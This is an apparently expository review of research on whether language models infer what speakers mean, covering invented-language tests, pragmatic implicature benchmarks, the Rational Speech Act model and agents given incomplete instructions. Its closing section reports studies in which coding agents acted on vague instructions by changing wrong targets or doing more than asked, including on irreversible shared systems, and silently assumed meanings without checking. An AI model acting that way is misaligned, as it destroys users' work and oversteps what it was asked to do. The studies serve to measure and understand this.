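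Later researchers have disagreed about how to interpret such drops. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models letter puzzles of the form "abc is to abd as ijk is to what?", but with the alphabet shuffled. People still did well, while the models did much worse. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when allowed to write and run code. If so, the models had understood the puzzle but could not count reliably.

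### Languages invented for the test

In counterfactual tasks, the model can still use most of a procedure it knows. Zimmerman and colleagues tried to prevent this in an experiment that tests the strong stochastic-parrot claim. They invented languages, described the rules in ordinary English and asked models to write or translate. They chose rules that make the correct output very unlikely as ordinary text, so a model that followed surface patterns would get it wrong.

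The study tested five set-ups: a Llama 3 base model, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model, GPT-4o (though listed as GPT-4 in the model details), and one Qwen3 model both with and without written reasoning. All are well behind the models of late 2026. Each set-up produced 50 outputs for each rule, and nearly every rule came in three wordings.

The hardest rule is a translation into a language of digits and punctuation marks. The prompt explains that zero is the space between words, nine is the verb "to be", eight is "cat" and three is a pronoun. Seven is a male parent. Adding five makes a word female, but on a verb it marks the past tense. Four marks possession on pronouns and six marks it on other words. An exclamation mark means a positive emotion, a hash sign means a negative one, and a dash ends the sentence. The model has to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad."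 The first sentence works out like this:

| English | Parts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Her | pronoun + female + possession | 354 |
| mother's | male parent + female + possession | 756 |
| cat | cat | 8 |
| was happy | to be + past + positive emotion | 95! |

Putting zeros between the words and a dash at the end gives `354075608095!-`. The second sentence adds `3408607095#-`. The prompt spells out the numbers and names the punctuation marks, so the model can't copy any part of the answer from it.

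With reasoning on, Qwen3 sometimes matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues scored near misses from 0 to 1 by how many short sequences of characters an output shared with the key. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. The scoring may be too strict. The prompt says that the exclamation mark attaches directly to the verb stem, so a careful reader could write 9!5 instead of 95!, and the researchers accept that their keys may not be the only correct answers.

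On an easier translation rule that used letters, all five set-ups gave answers closer to the answer key than random strings were. The prompt explains that John's grandfather is "he-before-before-John", or "vfmqimqiJohn". To translate "Mary's mother" as "pxmqiMary", the model has to go beyond what the prompt spells out and work out that a mother is female and only one generation back.

The story prompts test whether a model just repeats unusual material from its prompt. Each asks for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asks for nothing else. The second lists letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF and PX, and mentions that someone could build a language from them, but asks for the story in English. The third gives the same list and asks for the story in that language. The table shows the median percentage of letter pairs in the story that came from the list, after the researchers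 removed any text that wasn't part of the story.

| Model | No list, English story | List, English story | List, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

Including the list in the prompt had a small effect on the models' use of the pairs, while asking them to use it had a very large effect. The exception was the Llama base model, whose use of the pairs did not differ reliably between the two prompts that contained the list.

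In the remaining family of rules, every clause needs an extra verb that is irrelevant to the sentence and marked with the ending "-qw". The models mostly added a verb very close in meaning to the main one, with a median similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. When the prompt explicitly added that the verb should feel random and not be related to the other, the models could follow the request, and the median fell to between 0.17 and 0.34, even for the base model. The models also made systematic mistakes. In one story, GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which adds an unrelated verb but puts the ending on the main verb.

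Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, to check whether their rules might be in the training data. Only one phrase turned up, a paraphrase about zero being the space symbol, and the matches were about embroidery software and email links. They can't search the training data of closed models, though, and during early trials ChatGPT seemed to have retained a fragment of a rule weeks later.

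The experiment is good evidence against the claim that models only reproduce surface patterns, because the output 354075608095!- follows from the meaning of the rules and not from any common sequence of characters. The researchers present their results as proof that rule-following of this kind exists, "not evidence of human-equivalent understanding". They can't tell whether a model that failed misunderstood the rule or understood it but couldn't produce such strange text. Because the prompts state nearly everything the experimenters want, success shows that the content of an instruction controls the answer, but reveals little about whether a model can infer an unstated goal.

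### Familiar requests about nonsense

A test can also apply an ordinary instruction to new text. In the case of the Dutch bacon post, a model recovered much of a story whose content words were nonsense. Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*. They took 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction and replaced the content words with random nonsense words, but kept words like "the" and "into" and endings like "-ed". "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" might become "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". They then asked GPT-5.1 to translate each passage into normal English.

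They scored each translation with a program that represents texts as lists of numbers and measures how similar two texts are, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity to the original was 0.59. A vague translation might resemble any text of its kind, so they also compared each translation with a random passage from the same genre, which gave 0.43. The results were almost the same when they replaced every content word with "BLANK", so the model didn't need to see which words were repeated.

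The model could have recognised some passages from its training data, as it recovered an excerpt from *Great Expectations* almost perfectly. To test this, Lupyan and Yang matched nine passages from sources known to be in the training data with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The model averaged 0.69 on the familiar passages and 0.61 on the essays. The difference was not reliable, but with only nine pairs, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for familiar passages. Still, the model scored 0.92 on one essay and 0.54 on the Wikipedia text on the same topic, so it could do very well without having seen the original.

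The errors also suggest that the models were reconstructing passages rather than reciting them. In one example from Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, the original passage was about federal courts stopping Massachusetts from requiring extra information on hearing-aid labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle and the dispute over labels, but wrote about cigarettes instead of hearing aids. The researchers never saw a model recover the hearing aids, though a model reciting the passage should have done so.

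Lupyan and Yang report that base models can't do this task at all and that instruction-tuned models do it badly unless they reason first. This complicates the idea that tuning only exposes what a base model can already do, because written reasoning lets a model try out an interpretation and revise it. The similarity score is also crude, since a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details.

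Translating a passage doesn't require knowing why the user wants a translation, though, and the instruction itself was of a very common kind.

### Games without instructions

A more extreme test is to leave the instructions out. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had a language model play The Gostak, a text game from 2001 with English grammar and an invented vocabulary. When the model typed "Inspect glauds", the game printed "That's not a dape I recognise." After ten minutes, the model had worked out that a "dape" is a valid command and that the "gostak" is probably the player. Many of its other definitions were vague. Players have posted dictionaries of the game's words online, but models without web access couldn't translate the words until they had played the game.

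ARC-AGI-3 is a more systematic test of this ability. Its interactive games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game when the test came out, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

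These scores are hard to explain if models can only carry out tasks that someone has described to them. Developers had eight months in which they could have trained models on similar games, but a model would still have to work out the goal of each new game.

Finding the goal of a game is different from finding the goal of a speaker, though. A game's goal is fixed in its program, and the player can test a guess by seeing whether it ends the level, then try again if it doesn't. Someone who asks for an account of the Moon landing usually expects a suitable answer on the first attempt, and may accept a poor one without complaint. What they want also depends on what they know, what they think the listener knows and why they are asking. A model has to infer this from their words and circumstances, and can't discover it by pressing buttons. A model could therefore be excellent at ARC-AGI-3 and still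 misread people, or the reverse.

### Tracing answers to their training documents

All of these tests try to keep the relevant text out of the model's past. Researchers can also start from an answer and estimate which training documents contributed to it. A method called influence functions estimates how much more probable an answer would become if one document had counted slightly more in training. In simplified form:

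influence of document d on an answer ≈ ∇ log P(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log P(d)

Each ∇ term is the direction of parameter change that would make that text more probable. H describes how sharply the training error rises as the parameters change, and its inverse adjusts for this. If the document's direction, once adjusted, aligns with the answer's direction, learning the document helped produce the answer.

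*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining text. The researchers compared factual questions with simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were mostly different for each question. For the maths problems, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate steps. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. The researchers concluded that the models had learned procedures from documents that showed how to solve such problems.

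This supports a position between recall and working everything out afresh. A model that finds a slope by a learned procedure depends on its training text, but it isn't looking up the answer. The sample covered only a small part of the pretraining text, so Ruis and colleagues may have missed documents that contained answers. Their maths questions were also complete as written, so solving them didn't require the model to work out what a person wants from an incomplete request. A model might also have learned a procedure for doing that, by reading many conversations in which people guessed right or wrong.

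## Tests of meaning the speaker leaves unsaid

A model can carry out an explicit instruction without working out anything about the speaker, as long as the words contain everything the speaker wants. With implicatures and indirect requests, the model has to infer what the speaker leaves unsaid. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) includes a test item in which a man called Nate is on his way out of the house. His wife points to a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" She wants him to take the garbage with him. Her question is literally only about his plans, so a model that goes by the words alone will get her meaning wrong.

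A model might still pass such a test by following a familiar pattern. Hu and colleagues point out that text rarely explains an indirect request but may describe what happened next. For example, one character says it's cold, and another closes the window. From many scenes like this, a model could learn which remarks go with which actions. This explanation is less convincing for the garbage scene, because "Are you going out?" is usually a genuine question, and only the bag and the pointing make it a request.

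### How a listener can get from words to intent

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012, describes this kind of inference mathematically. Suppose a teacher says "Some of the students passed." This is literally true even if all of them passed. Most listeners conclude that some failed, because otherwise the teacher would have said "all". The model has three steps:

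L₀(m | u) ∝ [1 if u is true of m, otherwise 0] × P(m)

S(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u)^α

L(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

Here u is what the speaker says, m is a possible situation, P(m) is how likely m seemed beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to". L₀ is an imaginary literal listener, who rules out only the situations in which u is false. S is a speaker who prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the truth, and α, the speaker's rationality, sets how strong that preference is. L is a listener who hears u and tries to work out in which situation such a speaker would have said it.

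Suppose both situations seemed equally likely, α is 1, and the teacher could say only "some" or "all":

| Step | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener hears "some" | True in both situations | 0.5 for each |
| Literal listener hears "all" | True only if all passed | 1 for "all passed" |
| Teacher speaks when only some passed | "All" would be false | Says "some" with probability 1 |
| Teacher speaks when all passed | Weights of 0.5 for "some" and 1 for "all" | Says "some" with probability 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 |
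| Listener hears "some" | Weights of 1 for "not all" and 1/3 for "all" | "Some but not all" has probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 |

If α is 4, the teacher chooses words more carefully and the probability rises to 0.94. The probability also depends on what the listener already believed. If the listener was already 90% sure that everyone had passed, hearing "some" with α at 1 raises the probability of "not all" only from 0.10 to 0.19.

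Unlike the Bayesian account of task choice, the Rational Speech Act model explains why someone who wants a certain thing would use certain words. In this model, the speaker has something to convey and chooses among several ways of conveying it.

The result depends on what else the speaker could have said. If the teacher could just as easily have said "some but not all", the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the implicature disappears. Researchers often list the alternatives by hand, which works for a small experiment but not for open conversation. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had language models propose the alternatives and judge them, within a program that fixed the order of the steps. The models were good at proposing alternatives, and better at judging them intuitively than at applying the measures that the theories require.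 Language models can therefore supply the alternatives and judgements for the comparison, but the program controlled the comparison itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model makes it unprompted.

### Early tests and the effect of tuning

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on replies that imply yes or no. For example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and Juan answers, "I have to work." The researchers wrote two versions of each exchange, one saying that the reply meant yes and the other that it meant no. A model was correct if it gave the right version a higher probability. The test used 600 exchanges and six prompt wordings. Guessing would score 50%. Twenty people who also took the test averaged 86.2%, and the best scored 92%.

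| Training after next-token prediction | Model | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3, 175B | 57.7 |
| None | OPT, 13B | 61.0 |
| Dialogue | BlenderBot, 2.7B | 53.4 |
| One instruction per dataset | T0, 11B | 55.6 |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5, 11B | 60.8 |
| A new instruction for each example | Cohere-command, 52B | 60.2 |
| A new instruction for each example | text-davinci-001 (InstructGPT series) | 72.3 |
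| A new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8 |

GPT-4 reached the human level when the prompt asked it to reason in writing first. Ruis and colleagues concluded that tuning on a new instruction for each example produces pragmatic understanding much better than the other methods do.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the tuning method, because OpenAI had not published how it trained its models or how large they were. Cohere's model also scored only 60.2%, even though it had the favoured kind of tuning. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised its score to 72.8%, probably by showing what kind of answer was needed, since a single example can hardly teach a model what implicatures are. *PUB* (2024), a later collection of tests of pragmatic understanding, found that instruction tuning helped small models, but that large base models did about as well as tuned ones.

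Even so, GPT-3's score of 57.7% doesn't fit easily with the idea that tuning only gets a model to answer instead of continuing the document. The test compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to "yes" and "no", so a tendency to write something else couldn't lower its score. GPT-3 either had little ability to work out unstated meaning or needed more than the exchange itself to show it. With five worked examples, it scored 68.7%.

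Hu and colleagues chose wrong answers that would help show how a model had erred. For the garbage scene, these included the literal reading (Nate's wife wants to know his plans) and decoys (for example, she wants him to spend more time with the family). The best models they tested, a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, were highly accurate. When they were wrong, they tended to choose the literal reading, as people did. A model that only matched words in the story to words in the options should have chosen the decoys more often.

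The models did badly on jokes, irony and replies that break the rules of conversation. In one item, Leslie asks Jane about the man Jane was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable. A model can easily detect that the reply is off topic, but it must also infer that Jane doesn't want to discuss the man. Doing well on one kind of unsaid meaning didn't guarantee doing well on another, since an even larger Flan-T5 scored only 60.8% on the yes-or-no replies.

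Hu and colleagues took their results as evidence that models can show some pragmatic behaviour without being built to represent mental states. The models' answers alone can't show whether they developed such representations in training.

### Scores of newer models

Several models from 2025 and 2026 have taken the same two tests. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, report these scores, in percent, for models without any special training in pragmatics:

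| | Yes-or-no replies | Choosing among readings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 80.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 82.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| People | 86.2 | 86.4 |

These are small models, and on the yes-or-no replies the larger Qwen3 did about as well as GPT-4 had. That test leaves little room for improvement. People disagree with the answer key 14% of the time, partly because some exchanges have more than one reasonable reading and a few are marked with the wrong answer. A model that scored 95% might only be better than people at guessing which answers the test's writers intended.

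*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with engineers, doctoral students and high-school students on 13 abilities, one of which was pragmatic reasoning. The best model outscored all three groups on nine abilities, while the median model outscored people on only one, which was not pragmatic reasoning. The study had 36 participants and 153 questions, about a dozen per ability, so a small difference on any one ability means little. All 18 models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

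### Lawns and pizza

A harder test is whether a model reads the same kind of sentence differently when the situation calls for it. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested this with "if" sentences in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. When Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", people usually understand that he won't get the money otherwise. But when she says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", they understand that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

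The two sentences have the same logical form. "If p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so when p is false, q can be true or false. Logically, Paul might get 50€ without mowing, perhaps for cooking dinner. A listener has to infer that the payment depends on the mowing, and that the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry.

The researchers gave the task to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the crucial items, the condition was false, meaning the lawn was unmowed or John was not hungry. They asked whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money or there was pizza. The expected answers were no for the money and yes for the pizza. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for sentences like the lawn example and 57% of the time for sentences like the pizza example.

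The models did about as well as people on control items, where the condition was true, but much worse on the crucial ones. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept close to the logical reading, while eight others, including Llama 3.3 and Mistral 7B, treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97.2% of the lawn items but only 16.7% of the pizza items. The language made little difference. The researchers also couldn't predict a model's score from whether it was open or closed, whether it was a reasoning model, or which of two common architectures it had.

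Morosi and colleagues infer that these models follow a fixed rule instead of reasoning about the speaker. The expected answers differ for the two kinds of sentence, so a model that considered the situation should have changed its answer. Llama 3.3 barely changed its answers, saying yes to about 17% of the pizza items and at most 3% of the lawn items. The difference was no more than 17 points, compared with at least 45 for people. This is good evidence that Llama 3.3 applied nearly the same reading throughout this test.

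It is weaker evidence that people reason and models don't, because Morosi and colleagues classify models individually but report people's answers as averages. Each person also saw only three crucial items of each kind. If 57% of people always accepted the pizza and the other 43% treated every "if" as "only if", the average would also be 57%. A large minority of people could therefore have followed the same rule as Llama 3.3.

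The twelve models that kept to the logical reading may also have been answering a different question. It would be surprising if GPT-5 understood offers of payment less well than the much smaller Mistral 7B. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to only 11.1% of the lawn items and 2.8% of the pizza items. In most cases it probably replied that Mary's words don't settle the matter, which is logically correct but would have earned no marks. If it had always said yes or no, it would usually have claimed that Paul got paid for not mowing and that the pizza wasn't there, which is much less likely. "Based on what Mary says, is it true" sounds like a logic exercise, and a model trained on many such exercises might treat it as one.

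To find out, researchers could instead ask something Paul would want to know, such as whether he should expect any money. They could also add a remark that changes the situation, for example that Mary pays Paul 50€ every Saturday whatever he does. A model that follows a fixed rule should give the same answer as before.

Morosi and colleagues attribute the results to a bias towards literal meaning, which they trace to models' lack of real-world experience. That bias can't explain why the eight models treated "if" as "only if", because that reading adds to the literal meaning. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It re-examines a study that claimed models understood simple statements less well than people, and argues that the study overestimated people's performance and underestimated the models'. Questions that invited a reasonable inference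 were especially hard for both people and the weaker models. An older Llama model performed almost perfectly when judged by its probabilities.

### Training models to consider the alternatives

If models often miss unsaid meaning because they don't consider what else the speaker could have said, training them to do so should help. Park and colleagues tested this with PragReST, a method in which a model produces its own training material. In their main run, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote 6,000 questions about what someone meant, with answers, and then selected the better half.

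The model then answered these questions with a prompt that told it to compare the speaker's words with the alternatives. The prompt recommended reasoning of the form "If the speaker had intended X, they would likely have said Y." An untuned copy of the model judged the answers and accepted 2,816. Park and colleagues trained the model on 2,759 of these but left out the prompt, so that the model would learn to make the comparison without being told to. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, again using the untuned copy as judge.

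A control model went through the same stages with a prompt that told it to consider context and intended meaning, but not to compare alternatives. These are the accuracies in percent. In the third test, the model has to work out, for example, that "blue jacket" refers to a sailor.

| | Yes-or-no replies | Choosing among readings | Indirect names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B, before training | 82.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
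| Control | 84.3 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| PragReST | 86.5 | 85.8 | 80.3 |
| People | 86.2 | 86.4 | 80.0 |

PragReST brought the model to about the human level. The average gain was 5.5 points, but the control gained 3.0, so more than half of the improvement came without any instruction to compare alternatives. The remaining 2.5 points are less certain, because when Park and colleagues repeated the PragReST training three times, the model averaged 85.1% on the yes-or-no replies, less than a point above the control's single result.

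The change in the errors fits the theory better. On the test of choosing among readings, the Qwen3 models missed the speaker's intent in 22 cases, down from 40, and read the words too literally in 15, down from 30. Errors in which a model inferred more than the story supported did not decrease. A listener can tell by comparing alternatives that a speaker meant something more than the words, but can't always tell what the speaker meant.

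The model improved even though no person labelled the training questions and no stronger model supplied answers, so it must already have been able to find many of the intended meanings and recognise them as correct. Training made it use this ability more often. The experiments in which base models followed instructions after very little tuning suggested something similar.

The model had help from people, though, who wrote the prompt explaining how to compare alternatives and supplied descriptions and examples of each kind of unsaid meaning. Writing a question about a hidden meaning is also easier than answering one, because the writer chooses the meaning first. And the judge's verdicts matched people's on only 80 of the 100 answers that Park and colleagues checked.

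The Rational Speech Act model assumes a speaker who wants to be understood. Park and colleagues also tested their models on courtroom cross-examinations, where a witness may have good reason to hedge. People and the 14-billion-parameter model rated how much each answer damaged the witness's own side. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, the model's ratings matched people's at 0.047 before training and 0.062 after, a change much smaller than the variation between runs. A model can evidently match people on short, friendly exchanges and still be almost unable to recognize when a witness has said something damaging.

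### Whether a test for people can test a model

All of these comparisons depend on a score meaning the same thing for a model as for a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, arguing that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand in other ways, they may pass the exam without the understanding that passing shows in a person.

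To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S ⟹ f = f*

Anyone with a human interpretation who gets all of S right must have the concept right. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets all of S right but misinterprets the concept elsewhere. The name refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

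Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed on 40% of the requests to write an example and 40% of the requests to edit one. It misjudged whether an example was valid about 28% of the time. The published rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't.

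The models' answers were also inconsistent. Models wrote either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then had to say which it was. Their answer contradicted what they had been writing in 11% of cases (a score of 0.22, again doubled). In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered the new questions and then graded the answers. The grade was unexpected in about 31% of cases (a doubled score of 0.62). Claude once answered correctly that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

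A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions too, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. It also criticises the doubled figures and the lack of a human baseline. The lack of a baseline is a serious problem, because Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but did not measure how often people make them. Many people who know what a sonnet is would write a bad one, for example. The criticism of the doubling is also fair, but the post wrongly halves the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. Even its author doubts that people would fail at the halved rates.

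The condition in the formal argument is also stronger than necessary. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a human test is valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations, but a test also works if models misunderstand in ways people don't, provided that the questions catch those misunderstandings. The remedy would be to add questions. The researchers tried this by requiring models to judge several examples correctly as well as give the definition, but it improved the models' later performance only modestly.

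So the objection depends on whether models fail in unusual ways, and the evidence is mixed. The models that Hu and colleagues tested made literal errors, much as people do. But *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) looked at cases in which people and models solved visual puzzles with a rule the designers had not intended. In these cases models referred to objects much less than usual, while people didn't, which suggests that people and models were using different shortcuts.

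Newer models still have some of the inconsistency. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested how well models could judge whether an answer was acceptable and how well they could list all the acceptable answers. On one of the simplest types of problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower, and both had a large gap on computer code. These results show that a high score for recognising answers can overstate what a model will produce. They don't prove that models misunderstand in a way people don't, because neither model was allowed to reason in writing first and people also find it hard to make a complete list.

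Most tests of implicature ask a model to recognise a meaning that someone else has already put into words. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was one of the two best models at choosing among readings, and it got 70.6% of the yes-or-no replies right. But when Ruis and colleagues asked it "Have you seen my phone?", it replied, "Yes, I have seen your phone."

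## What models do when a request leaves the goal open

When a model gives a literal reply about a lost phone, the user can ask again. Mistakes are harder to undo when the model is an agent, which can use software tools to do things such as delete files. Tests of implicature usually have one correct reading, but many everyday requests fit several goals. Researchers study these requests by recording whether a model acts on the likeliest goal, asks the user which goal they meant, or just picks one.

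### When to infer, ask or guess

Any of these can be the right choice. Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the spare copy of my report", and there are two slightly different copies, one in a folder called Home and one in a folder called Work. Answering a question would take the user one minute. If p is the probability of the likelier goal and L is the cost of a mistake, acting at once costs (1 − p) × L on average. Asking is better when

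(1 − p) × L > cost of asking

| Situation | p | L (minutes) | Average cost of acting (minutes) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggests which copy is the spare, and the user can easily restore a deleted file | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Guess |
| The user has just been editing the Work copy, and restoring a file takes five minutes | 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | Infer that Home is the spare and delete it |
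| The same, but deletion is permanent and could destroy ten hours of work | 0.9 | 600 | 60 | Ask |

In the second situation, an agent that ignored the user's recent editing would put p at 0.5. Acting would then waste 2.5 minutes on average, so the agent would have to ask the user a question that inferring the goal would have made unnecessary.

Dong, Hu and colleagues used a general version of this rule in *Value of Information* (2026), comparing possible questions by how much their likely answers would improve the final choice. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated what users wanted and how they would reply, and an algorithm used those estimates to decide whether to ask. This did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. Models can therefore supply useful estimates for deciding whether to ask, but the experiment doesn't show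 that they apply the rule unprompted. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts that people follow a similar rule and ask most when they are unsure and a mistake would be serious.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with incomplete instructions. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions on a folder. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary (ambiguous goal) or an instruction that only named the file (missing goal).

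The researchers paired five models with four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and run its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored every run against the complete task, even when the agent had not seen all of it. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate that replaces the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version. All figures are percentages.

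| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both | Both, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
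| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The low scores don't show that the agents were bad at inferring goals. Nobody could tell from a file's name that the user wanted to know how many lines it had. The agents also weren't told about the missing constraints. They could have inferred some of them, since a considerate person might stay away from a file of login details without being told, but the scores don't separate those constraints from ones that nobody could guess.

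The agents could have asked for clarification, but they seldom did. With three of the harnesses, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions, and with the fourth in 26.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two best models with complete instructions but the two worst with incomplete ones, where they succeeded in 17.0% and 13.6% of runs, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Accounting for the estimated benefit of having their questions answered didn't change the ranking.

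Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied the harm agents can do when they act on vague instructions. They used 69 tasks in releasing software and keeping it running (DevOps), such as deleting an unused branch of code or undoing a release. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction described the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread. The correct action and the simulated system stayed the same across the wordings. The agents could run commands without permission or stop and ask.

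The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The main cause was an unclear target. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the actions were safe, compared with 8.6% when it used a description that fitted several things. With those vague descriptions, the agent acted on the wrong target in 75.1% of the runs. In the logs, the agents chose a plausible candidate instead of checking which one the user meant.

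The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, which suggests that they partly recognised the problem. But they acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared system and be impossible to undo (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An agent that considered the harm a mistake could do should have asked much more often in the more dangerous case. However, only the wording of the instruction signalled the danger, so an agent that inspected the simulated system would have found no difference between the two cases.

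How often an agent asked also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's harness and in 10.5% with another. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in roughly 40% of runs with either harness it used, and DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7%. Two of these three models are small, so stronger models may be more careful. The Codex-5.1-mini results show that a model's failure to ask doesn't prove it can't recognize when a question is needed.

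### Noticing a gap and filling it

*ClarEval* (2026) found that the most common failure of coding agents given a single ambiguous request was to silently assume what it meant. An agent told to "clean up" some data, for instance, might assume this means deleting entries with missing values. It may not have noticed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these explanations with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked ten models whether the questions were ambiguous, most recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers just asked the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

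The models seem to have recognised much more ambiguity than they acted on, but the gap is smaller than it looks because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Some of their correct judgements probably came from that bias. A wrong guess about *Annie* does little harm, because the user can ask again. A model could also name all three actresses instead of guessing or asking, an approach that *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) develops. The models were old, with none newer than GPT-4.1.

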